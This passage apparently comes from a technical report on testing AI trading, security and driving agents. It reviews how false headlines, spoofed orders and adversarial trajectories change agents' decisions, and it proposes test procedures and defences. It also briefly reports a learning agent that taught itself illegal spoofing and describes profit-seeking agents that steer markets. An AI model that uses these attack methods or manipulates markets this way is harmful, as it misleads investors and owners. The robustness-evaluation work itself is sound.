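| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Fabricated facts, the most dangerous kind of false information, changed GPT-5's decisions less than half as often as GPT-4o's, although Wang and Saxena conclude from the last column that GPT-5 is no safer. GPT-5's 45% may also include changes the attacks didn't cause. GPT-4o-mini made the same decision in all 150 repeats without an attack, but Wang and Saxena report no such check for GPT-5, whose randomness they could not reduce. In the production records that Barton and colleagues studied, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of repeated situations without an attack. GPT-5 is also no longer among the strongest models, so the table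 is weak evidence about current ones.

How a tester presents false information can determine the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false item came in a separate block marked as adversarial, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same content appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. Only the second figure is relevant to an agent's owner, because real attackers don't mark their false items as adversarial.

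### When a changed decision is a failure

A good agent should change its decision when a chief executive really is arrested. Wang and Saxena did not test true reports of this kind, so their 62% partly measures how strongly the agent reacts to dramatic news, true or false. They also acknowledge that adding text may itself have had some effect. The experiment with credibility cues is evidence against this, because the versions without cues also added text and had no effect.

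Their rule counts any change in the decision, even one that doesn't help the attacker. In a separate set of 990 runs with specific false events, the decision changed in 543 (55%), including 474 (48% of all runs) where it changed to exactly the trade the attacker wanted. In most of the other 69, the agent cancelled a purchase after false bad news, which an attacker would probably also welcome. The rule therefore overstates the attacker's control only slightly.

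The financial harm is much less clear. The agent traded with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. Over two months and six stocks, a daily campaign of false good news left it an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose strongly. A campaign of false bad news cost it $309 on average. The attacker controlled the agent's trades but not the market prices that determined whether they made money. The false good news also exposed the owner to more risk, since the account's largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average.

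In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured returns directly by simulating one October of trading in about 100 large stocks, many of them in technology. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with fabricated news. The agent therefore did better with no news than with fabricated news, but the comparison covers a single month and ignores trading costs. At the volatility the researchers report, one month's return has a standard deviation of between 4 and 9 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

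A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with the fabricated news, and its largest fall was 1.0%. Yan and colleagues suggest that its fixed structure reduced the attack's effect. But it kept only 27% of its money invested, compared with 69% for the first agent, and that may be why its losses were small. The paper's results table gives no figures for the second agent without the attack, so the effect of the attack on it is unclear.

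*TradeTrap* also covers a much more powerful attacker, who controls the tools that supply the agent's prices and news. When the agent was given false prices that fell and then rebounded, it bought during the fake crash and sold everything the next day. Its decisions made sense given what it was shown. Results like this give owners a reason to protect the connection to the data supplier, but they are little evidence of what an attacker with only a social media account could do.

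### Agents that resist by doing nothing

A test that counts changed decisions would give a perfect score to an agent that never reacts to anything. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in *TraderBench*, where they tested 12 models on clean cryptocurrency prices, noisy prices, prices with false breakouts, and prices with false signals aimed at common trading rules. Seven models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 in every condition. The researchers infer that these models hardly traded or just held what they had bought, but confirming this would require a record of their trades.

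The other models' results show why flat scores are a poor goal. Gemma3-27B scored 62.7 on clean prices, the highest of all, but 34.2 on noisy ones. Its score had further to fall because it was using the prices, and even its worst score was slightly better than those of the seven flat models. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 stayed near 47 throughout, which looks more like real resistance. With only six trading tasks, the details are uncertain, and GPT-4o probably scored higher with false signals (49.1) than on clean prices (43.1) by luck.

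A simple comparison separates idle agents from discerning ones. Show the agent true and fabricated reports of the same kind, and calculate

$$D = P(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{true report}) - P(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{fabricated report})$$

Only an agent that can tell true news from false gets a $D$ close to 1. An agent that ignores all news or believes all of it has a $D$ of 0.

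### Choosing which source to trust

Agents with research tools can look for better evidence before they act. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with CAIA, a set of 178 questions about cryptocurrency markets. Misleading posts are common in these markets, but blockchains, the public records of transactions, hold reliable data. Seventeen models could use 23 tools, which were enough to answer every question. The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.4% correctly, compared with 80% for junior analysts.

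The agents often searched the wrong sources. Web and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of their tool calls, and specialized blockchain tools made up 35.6%. All 17 models failed a question about how many tokens a platform had launched in a particular month. A single call to the right data service would have answered it, but the models typically relied on old blog posts and speculation on social media.

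Dai and colleagues blame manipulation for many such errors. But their questions contain no planted falsehoods, so the results can't distinguish an agent misled by a scammer from one that found an outdated page. The gap between GPT-5 and the analysts is also uncertain. The 16 analysts answered only a tenth of the questions, about 18, and the choice of those questions alone could give their average a standard error of up to 9 points. CAIA is better evidence about the agents' habits, at least for models from 2025. A tester can likewise record which sources an agent consulted before each decision, since an agent that reached the right answer through an unreliable source may get the next one wrong.

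### Orders placed to be cancelled

False evidence can also be numerical. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can fill them, and it is illegal in the United States. Suppose other traders have placed orders to buy 1,000 shares and sell 1,000 near the current price. A spoofer who already owns shares adds orders to buy 3,000 more, slightly below the highest existing bid. Buy orders now make up 80% of the total, which looks like strong demand. If others respond by bidding higher, the spoofer sells to them and cancels the fake orders.

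Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a spoofer, a trader who places fake orders, in a market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of them predicted short-term price moves from the list of open orders and lost money to the spoofer. Larger fake orders hurt them more, up to a limit. The other 1,000 traders, who either compared the price with their own estimate of the share's value or placed random orders around such an estimate, ended up better off. Byrd attributes this to the ten order-book readers no longer being able to profit at their expense.

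Whether an agent needs a spoofing test therefore depends on its inputs. An agent that trades on order-book data clearly needs one, while one that compares prices with company accounts is less exposed, though the simulation doesn't prove that it would always gain. Owners of agents that learn by trial and error should also test whether their agents learn to spoof, because Byrd's learning agent did so on its own when it was rewarded only for profit.

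Attackers can also automate the search for effective fake orders. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, used mathematical optimization to find orders that would mislead price predictors. On historical data, this method rediscovered known spoofing strategies. The predictors they attacked were right only 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how well professional systems would resist. Unlike posting a false headline, spoofing carries the risk that someone will fill the order before the spoofer cancels it.

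### Movements that mislead a driving agent

A trajectory predictor, the part of a driving system that forecasts other road users' paths from their recent movements, can mistake a car's slight drift to the left for the start of a turn. The agent may then brake for no reason, or fail to brake when the other car cuts across.

Many early attacks on these predictors were physically impossible, because researchers altered the recorded positions directly. Acceleration depends on three successive positions, recorded $\Delta t$ seconds apart:

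$$a_t \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Moving only the middle position by a distance $\delta$ changes the acceleration by $2\delta/\Delta t^2$. With positions recorded every 0.1 seconds, a 15 cm shift changes the acceleration by 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. An ordinary car could not drive the altered path, even though it looks almost the same on a map.

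Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on 1,024 left turns that people had driven in a simulator. They attacked Trajectron++, a popular predictor, which had to forecast the next 1.2 seconds. Each attack below is designed to maximize the average forecast error.

| What the attack may change | Average forecast error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
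| Recorded positions | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Recorded positions, within statistical limits | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, within a car's limits | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| The same, with the original manoeuvre still possible | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The two attacks on recorded positions would also have required turns with a radius of less than 5 cm. Without the condition in the last row, an attack can make the false forecast come true. For example, a driver who plans to turn left might approach in a way that makes the agent expect otherwise. If that approach leaves the car unable to turn left, the agent's forecast is correct. With the condition, the error is about twice the normal one, which is a real effect but a sixteenth of what the first attack seemed to achieve.

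Larger effects are possible over longer forecasts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, tried to make a car seem to be turning, speeding up or slowing down. An attack succeeded if it shifted the forecast by at least 2 m sideways or 3 m along the road, with a path that satisfied a model of how vehicles move. The attacks succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against predictors without a map and in 41% against one with a map. On average, they changed the car's path by less than 0.45 m. Because the positions in these recordings are half a second apart, a 15 cm shift requires a change in acceleration of only 1.2 m/s² by the formula above, which helps explain why such small alterations can pass a physical check.

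These rates don't show how often a driver could deceive an agent on a road. The search ran up to 1,000 trial forecasts for each scene and measured success against a recording of what happened next. A driver would have neither the time for that many trials nor such a recording. An attacker could practise in a simulator, but would then need a movement that works even when other cars behave differently than they did in the simulator.

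A wrong forecast matters only if it changes what the agent does. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), extra training on adversarial scenes gave the planner DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on an open-loop test with adversarial recordings. But in closed-loop tests it still crashed in 38.8% of runs, no fewer than before the extra training. The final test of a deceptive movement should therefore be closed-loop.

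### A procedure for testing

A test of false information could proceed as follows:

1. State what the adversary can touch, what they know and how many attempts they have. Posting a headline, placing orders, driving one car and controlling a data supplier call for separate tests.
2. Collect true but surprising reports, and write fabricated ones of the same kind and style. The true ones should be more recent than the model's training cutoff, or the model may simply remember that they are true.
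3. Insert each report where it would normally appear, without a label. In other runs, insert neutral text of the same length or nothing at all.
4. Repeat the test with the agent in different positions, such as planning to buy, planning to do nothing and already owning the share.
5. Decide in advance what counts as harm, such as money lost or a crash that the deception caused.
6. Let the run continue after the attack, because an agent with a memory may keep acting on a false report.
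7. Set each defence so that it rejects the same share of true reports, for example 5%, and compare the shares of attacks stopped.
8. Let the attacker adapt to the defence, within the stated budget, and test again.

The definition of harm can change the result considerably. In *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic, one version of the method caused a crash in 92.8% of attempts, but 68.8% met a stricter rule that required the designated car to cause the crash without breaking traffic rules or involving other vehicles.

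Step 7 is necessary because any filter can stop every attack by rejecting all news. Suppose one filter stops 90% of fabricated reports and rejects 30% of true ones, while another stops 60% and rejects 5%. Testers can tell which recognizes lies better only after adjusting the first filter to reject 5% of true reports as well. They also need enough true reports to measure that rate precisely. If a filter rejects ten of 200 true reports, the 95% interval for the rate is about 2% to 9%.

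Whether a filter is worth using depends on how common lies are. Let $n_T$ and $n_F$ be the numbers of true and fabricated surprising reports, $f$ and $s$ the shares of each that the filter rejects, and $c_T$ and $c_F$ the costs of ignoring a true report and of acting on a fabricated one. The filter pays for itself if

$$n_F\, s\, c_F > n_T\, f\, c_T$$

If there are 100 true reports for every fabricated one, a filter with $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$ rejects five true reports for every 0.6 fabricated ones. The filter is then worth using only if acting on a fabricated report does more than about eight times as much harm as missing a true one. That may well be so for an agent that stakes most of its money on one headline.

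### Which defences help

A filter that reads only the text of a report has a built-in limit. Let $P_F$ and $P_T$ be the probabilities of different texts among fabricated and true surprising reports, and let $A$ be the set of texts that the filter rejects. The definition of total variation distance, which also limited how far a benchmark score can mislead, gives

$$P_F(A) \le P_T(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P_F, P_T)$$

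If an attacker imitates real news so well that the distance is 0.1, a filter that rejects 5% of true reports can stop at most 15% of fabricated ones. Better filtering software cannot raise this limit. The text does not contain the information that separates a true report from a good imitation, so a defence has to use something other than the text.

**Source checks** accept or reject a report based on its origin. For example, an agent could act only on company announcements with a verifiable filing number. This would stop an attacker who can only post on social media, but the agent would also ignore genuine news that breaks elsewhere first. Source checks don't catch false statements from a genuine source, such as the 2013 report, which came from the AP's real account.

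**Cross-checking**, or comparing a report with other evidence, works well when the agent already has the relevant facts. For example, an ordinary program can recalculate a share's indicators and reject a headline that misstates them. The map that helped the predictor in *DTP-Attack* may have worked similarly, by making some false turns implausible. The predictor with a map was also more accurate without an attack, so its advantage isn't purely defensive.

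An agent can't calculate whether someone has been arrested, so it needs a second, independent source. If two outlets each have a 1% chance of carrying a given false report and their errors are independent, the chance that both carry it is one in 10,000. If the second outlet copies the first, the chance that both carry it is one in 100. Attackers can also falsely claim that several sources agree. Such claims changed 62% of decisions in the main test by Wang and Saxena, who recommend checking against separate feeds but did not test that defence. In 2013, checking other news agencies could have exposed the false report, but an agent that waits for a second source will also react late to genuine news.

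**Aggregation** has several agents examine the evidence before one of them trades. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three multi-agent arrangements on eight stocks. The single agent changed its decision in 75% of attacks. The trader changed its decision in 28% of attacks when a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to the trader, and in 9% when three analysts reported to a coordinator, who passed the trader a summary. When three analysts debated and the trader read the whole discussion, the figure was 74%, so adding agents is not enough by itself. The false claim appeared in the agents' messages in every run. The coordinator's summary was cautious and the trader did not act on it, whereas the debate produced an apparent consensus.

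The 9% is the best result for any defence in the study, but it may overstate the benefit. Wang and Saxena estimate that the arrangement has almost no false alarms. They base this on an ordinary news feed, where it traded one stock in eight, as the single agent did. They did not test it on true reports of arrests or resignations. A trader that disregards a false report of an arrest because the summary is cautious might disregard a true one for the same reason.

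Aggregation also assumes that the adversary can't reach the agents inside the system. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which attackers manipulated the agent responsible for risk and reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. Majority voting also failed once the attackers controlled most of the voters.

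An owner can also limit the damage without knowing which reports are true. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, one false report typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 available to it. A rule enforced outside the model that allowed at most $2,000 on unconfirmed news would cut that amount by seven-eighths. The agent would earn less from true reports that it acted on early. The limit would also have to cover all unconfirmed reports together, because an attacker could otherwise get the agent to commit the same $16,000 by posting eight false reports.

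## Changed goals and predictions that alter their own outcome

An agent can also go wrong when all its evidence is true and nobody is trying to deceive it. Its owner's priorities may change, or its forecasts may change the events they predict. High accuracy on past data rules out neither problem, because accuracy doesn't depend on what the owner wants, and past data contain no reactions to forecasts the agent had not yet made.

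### A new goal for the same data

A goal has changed if the agent's owner would now assign a different loss (a number for how bad a result is) to the same result. This can happen even when the data have not changed. For example, a fund's new mandate may limit risk, downtime may become more expensive for a factory, or a taxi operator may weigh safety against progress differently from the benchmark used to rank its planner.

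Suppose that a trading agent forecasts a return on shares of $m$ above cash, with standard deviation $s$. It invests a fraction $w$ of the money so as to maximize

$$w\,m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,w^2 s^2$$

where $\lambda$ expresses how much the owner dislikes risk. The best choice is $w = m/(\lambda s^2)$. With $m = 5\%$, $s = 20\%$ and $\lambda = 1.25$, the agent should invest all the money. If a new mandate doubles $\lambda$, it should invest half, although its forecast is the same and just as accurate.

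Some network defenders have an explicit weight of this kind. In *DeepStage* (2026), a system for defending against multi-stage intrusions, the reward is the security gained minus $\lambda$ times the action's operational cost. Security counts for more in later stages, such as data theft. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an outside party rated the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each class of machine from 1 to 5, and these ratings became the costs. The cost of restricting a machine's outside connections was half that of shutting down its application.

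An owner can compare numbers like these with current priorities, for example by asking how many hours of downtime they would accept to prevent one compromised server. This is harder if some penalties are hidden, such as the penalty for using Restore, which CAGE 4's reward tables omit. Hicks and colleagues recommend justifying and documenting the reward, because an agent with the wrong reward can appear successful without defending the network.

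### Where to set the alarm

The effect of a new goal is easiest to calculate for a single decision. Suppose that a predictor gives a probability $p$ that an alert is a real attack, and the agent must either isolate the machine or leave it alone. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed attack, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Isolating the machine has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The agent should therefore isolate the machine if

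$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the probability threshold above which raising an alarm has a lower expected cost than staying silent. If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. When a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 0.1. If downtime becomes more expensive and a false alarm also costs 9, the threshold rises to 0.5. Doubling both costs would leave the threshold unchanged because it depends only on their ratio.

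A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Calibration has nothing to do with costs, so a calibrated forecast survives the change. Take an invented set of 1,000 alerts:

| Forecast probability of attack | Alerts | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 |

At the old threshold of 0.1, the agent isolates 400 machines, 230 of them needlessly, and misses 12 attacks. Under the new costs, these errors cost $9 \times (230 + 12) = 2{,}178$. If the owner raises the threshold to 0.5 without retraining the predictor, the agent isolates 100 machines, 20 of them needlessly, and misses 102 attacks. The cost falls by about half, to $9 \times (20 + 102) = 1{,}098$.

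A policy trained on the old costs may output only "isolate" or "leave alone". The owner then can't tell the 30% alerts from the 80% ones and does best to ignore all of the policy's outputs, at a cost of 1,638. To do better, the developers have to retrain the policy with the new costs.

Besides being calibrated, the predictor has to separate cases near the new threshold as well as near the old one. A predictor that gave each of the 400 more suspicious alerts a 42.5% probability of being an attack would still be calibrated, since 170 of them are attacks, but under the new costs the agent would ignore them all.

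Some forecasts also depend on the agent's own policy. If the agent used to isolate machines early, intruders will rarely have reached the main server in past data. A forecast based on that data will be too optimistic once the agent waits for stronger evidence before isolating a machine.

### Rewards for a network defender

The reward also affects how well a defender learns. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders with five rewards in two simulators. Yawning Titan is a simple chain of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE is the 13-machine company network from earlier sections. For each set-up, they ran training 25 times and tested each resulting defender for 1,000 episodes.

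For a fair comparison, each defender's score is the largest number of machines the attacker controlled at any moment in a step. This includes machines that the defender cleaned before the step ended, which the usual reward omits. The table gives the average per step, and lower is better. The "worst outcome" is the loss of every machine in Yawning Titan and disruption of the operational server in MiniCAGE.

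| Reward in training | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 while the network is safe | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, and −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | – | – |
| The simulator's default, with many penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the simple rewards for a safe network did much better than the default reward. But rewarding only what the owner wants is not enough, because a defender also needs frequent feedback. A defender that learns only from total defeat gets less feedback as it improves, which may explain the result in the third row. Bates and colleagues say the positive rewards work partly because each episode starts with a safe or nearly safe network.

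The default reward could be at a disadvantage because it was designed for a different balance of aims than the scoring rule, which treats all machines alike. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the reward that subtracts a point for each compromised machine is close to the scoring rule and did no better than the default.

The evidence from MiniCAGE is more mixed. The best simple reward did better than the default, 1.29 against 1.41, but the difference is only just statistically significant. Its worst results were clearly worse than the default's, although Bates and colleagues conclude that such rewards lead to lower-risk policies. Its defenders also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for the default. But the attacker had privileged access to machines 22.3 times per episode instead of 34.1, mostly on less important user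 machines.

The better defender therefore depends on the owner's goal. On those last two counts alone, the default is preferable if one disruption of the server does more harm than about 47 cases of privileged access ($11.8/0.25$). That might well be true for a factory that runs its machinery from the server, but it might not be for a law firm worried about stolen documents.

### Patterns that break when people use them

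A reward is a measure of what the owner wants, and measures can stop working when people or agents aim for them. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart similarly observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a company pays its security staff for each alert they close, the number of closed alerts will soon be a poor measure of security.

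Robert Lucas made a more precise argument about forecasts. Economists of the time described the economy with equations such as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ includes government policy, $\theta$ is a set of fitted parameters and $e$ is chance. To evaluate a new policy, they changed $x$ and left $\theta$ alone. But $\theta$ summarizes how people decide what to buy, produce and charge, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. As Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a new policy will generally change $\theta$ too. One example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Once people expect higher inflation, they take it into account when setting wages and prices, so permanent inflation need not buy permanently lower unemployment.

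Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors, but this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of untried policies. A trading agent's backtest has the same weakness if the agent will trade on a much larger scale than anyone did in the data. Lucas attributed drift to technological change as well as to people's reactions.

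Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody manipulates the measure, though manipulation is often involved. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest way home from a concert. The drivers aren't trying to manipulate the app, but so many follow its advice that the road fills up and is no longer the fastest.

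In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such effects that reliable economic forecasting was impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows a public forecast $\hat y$, with both between 0 and 1. The difference $R(\hat y) - \hat y$ is at least zero when $\hat y = 0$ and at most zero when $\hat y = 1$. If people's reaction has no sudden jumps, the difference must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast will come true even though it is public.

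### Retraining on the agent's own effects

The usual response to drift is to retrain the predictor on recent data. When the predictor itself causes the drift, each retraining causes more of it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles down. Let $\theta$ now stand for the predictor's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the probabilities of the data $z$ that follow when it is in use. With loss $\ell$, they define two kinds of predictor:

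$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively stable predictor has the lowest loss on the data that its own use brings about, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest loss when every predictor is measured on the data that its own use would bring about.

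Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, measures how firmly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, which limits how far the parameters move when the model is retrained on the changed data. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\gamma/\beta$, or if the loss is not both strongly convex and smooth, retraining can fail to converge.

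Suppose that an agent publishes a forecast of how far a share will move, in basis points. Without a forecast the average move would be 10, but traders react to the last forecast $\theta$, so the average becomes $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. The agent minimizes squared error, for which $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the limit is 1. (The sensitivity here is the size of $\varepsilon$, whatever its sign.) Each retraining sets the new forecast to the latest average:

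$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

| Retraining | Forecast if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Forecast if $\varepsilon = -1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 15.9 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, traders who follow the forecast push the price further in the same direction, and the forecast approaches 20. With $\varepsilon = -1.2$, they trade against it so strongly that each correction overshoots. A forecast of about 4.5 would come true, but retraining makes the forecast swing ever more widely around that value. In both cases, a forecast of 10 would look best in a backtest on data from before publication, with no average error.

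Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, four retrainings remove more than 90% of the initial error, but at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ it takes 22, or almost two years of monthly updates. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the quantity that controls convergence also determines whether valid uncertainty ranges are achievable, so adding an error margin may not fix a forecast that provokes strong reactions.

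If reactions are sudden, there may be no stable forecast. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Every driver might avoid a bridge, for instance, when an app predicts it will be busy. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 and is always completely wrong. A constant forecast of one half would halve the error.

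### Why a stable predictor can be a bad one

A predictor's stability is easy to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest collecting data under current conditions, training a new predictor on them and testing whether it beats the one in use. If it doesn't, the one in use is stable. But these data don't show how people would have reacted to a different predictor, so the check can't be used to tell whether a better one exists.

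Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors are close together when reactions are weak. With stronger reactions, retraining can converge to the worst predictor available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Their example is abstract, but it is easy to turn into a trading problem. An agent takes a position $\theta$ between −10 and 10, and copycats then move the price by $z = 0.75\,\theta$. The agent's loss is its trading cost minus its gain:

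$$\ell = \tfrac12\theta^2 - \theta z$$

Retraining treats the last price move as fixed, and the best response to a fixed $z$ is $\theta = z$. Each new position is therefore 0.75 times the previous one, and the agent ends up with no position and no profit. If the agent allowed for the copycats, it would find that its loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2 - 0.75\,\theta^2 = -0.25\,\theta^2$, which makes zero the worst possible position. A position of 10 in either direction earns 25.

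An owner should not necessarily want that optimum, because the profit comes entirely from getting other traders to move the price, which looks a lot like market manipulation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting well under current conditions) from steering (changing the conditions so that the loss falls). An agent that minimizes its loss after deployment will do both unless its owner restricts it.

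Accuracy can also be the wrong goal, because some forecasts are meant to prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical prediction that leads to timely treatment. Likewise, a warning that an intruder will reach the payroll server is most useful when the defender uses it to keep the intruder out. Scoring that warning against the outcome would count it as a mistake, so it is better to compare the damage the network suffers with and without such warnings.

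### What strong reactions leave intact

Most of these results require reactions to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows what retraining can still achieve when they are strong. Part of the outcome must be independent of the forecast, like the 10 basis points in the example. Hardt calls this part the stable signal, here $s$. Training with a penalty $\delta$ on large forecasts changes the update to

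$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{s + \varepsilon\,\theta_t}{1 + \delta}$$

This converges if the size of $\varepsilon$ is below $1 + \delta$, so a large enough penalty makes the forecast settle for any constant reaction. For $\varepsilon = -1.2$, a penalty of 0.5 is enough, and the forecast settles at $10/2.7 \approx 3.7$. But the average move that follows is $10 - 1.2 \times 3.7 \approx 5.6$, so the forecast is too low.

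With a positive reaction, the error can be much larger. If $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 3$, the forecast settles at 10 while the actual average is 40. Hardt argues that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives, even if the levels are wrong. A correct ranking may be enough for a trading agent that buys the ten highest-ranked shares, but a network defender with a cost threshold needs correct probabilities.

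The ranking is reliable only if people react equally strongly to every forecast. Suppose one share has a stable signal of 10 and nobody reacts to forecasts about it, while another has a signal of 8 and a reaction of 0.5. Without a penalty, the forecasts settle at 10 and 16, so the share with the weaker signal ranks first. Hardt's formula for unequal reactions accounts for this. Reactions probably differ between shares, because the same orders move the price of a small company more than that of a large one.

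Two retrainings are enough to measure a constant reaction. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the forecast rises from 10 to 15 and then to 17.5. The ratio of the second change to the first is $2.5/5 = 0.5$, which equals $\varepsilon$. The stable signal is then $15 - 0.5 \times 10 = 10$, and the developers can calculate the stable forecast, $10/(1 - 0.5) = 20$, without further retraining.

This shortcut fails if the world changes in the meantime. Suppose the stable signal rises from 10 to 12 just before the second retraining. The forecast then goes from 10 to 15 to 19.5, the ratio is 0.9, and the same calculation gives a stable forecast of 60 instead of the correct 24. Hardt notes that a single series of retrainings can't separate the two effects without further assumptions.

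### Detecting the effect

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors can detect that the data have changed, but they too cannot determine whether the predictor caused the change. To find out, someone has to vary the forecasts on purpose.

The simplest experiment, which Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) analyse in *Actions Have Consequences*, gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Random assignment is essential, because cases that normally receive different predictions would have different outcomes anyway. If the outcome occurs with probability $a_0$ in one group and $a_1$ in the other, they estimate that each group needs at least

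$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(a_0 + a_1) - (a_0 + a_1)^2}{2\,(a_0 - a_1)^2}$$

cases, at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 98 cases per group, but telling 10% from 12% takes about 1,880. Even then, the test would find a real effect only about half the time, because at this size the expected result lies right at the limit of significance. An 80% chance requires about twice as many cases. The method also assumes that the effect is similar for all cases, since opposite effects could cancel out.

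A trading agent could measure how much its trades move prices by skipping a random selection of them and comparing price changes after the trades it made and those it skipped. Small effects would be very hard to detect. If a share's daily return has a standard deviation of 200 basis points and the agent's trades move the price by 5 basis points, the agent would need about 25,000 independent cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large fund may have that many, but a new agent won't.

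In network security, deciding at random whether to isolate a machine could let a real attack through. Random decisions do the least harm near the alarm threshold, where isolating a machine and leaving it alone have about the same expected harm. A defender could randomize only those cases and then check, for example, whether staff whose machines it isolated were more likely to switch to personal laptops. The result would apply only to alerts near the threshold.

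Attackers' reactions affect which files or connections arrive later, so they require a different test. Gower-Winter and colleagues divide the range of inputs into regions, give every case in a region the same prediction, and swap the predictions after a fixed period. They then check whether cases become more or less common where the prediction favours them. The test worked well on mostly artificial data, but up to 20% of runs produced false detections despite a 1% significance level. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, so a company might run it on decoy machines.

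Comparing drivers who see a traffic forecast with drivers who don't can miss the forecast's effect, because both groups share the same roads. If half the drivers leaving a concert see a forecast and crowd onto a side road, traffic changes for the other half too. A navigation company should instead compare whole evenings or districts with and without the forecast. The number of evenings or districts then limits the precision, however many cars there are. For a self-driving car, testers can change its forecast of another driver in a closed-loop simulator and keep the rest of the scene the same, but the accuracy of the result depends on how realistically the simulated driver behaves.

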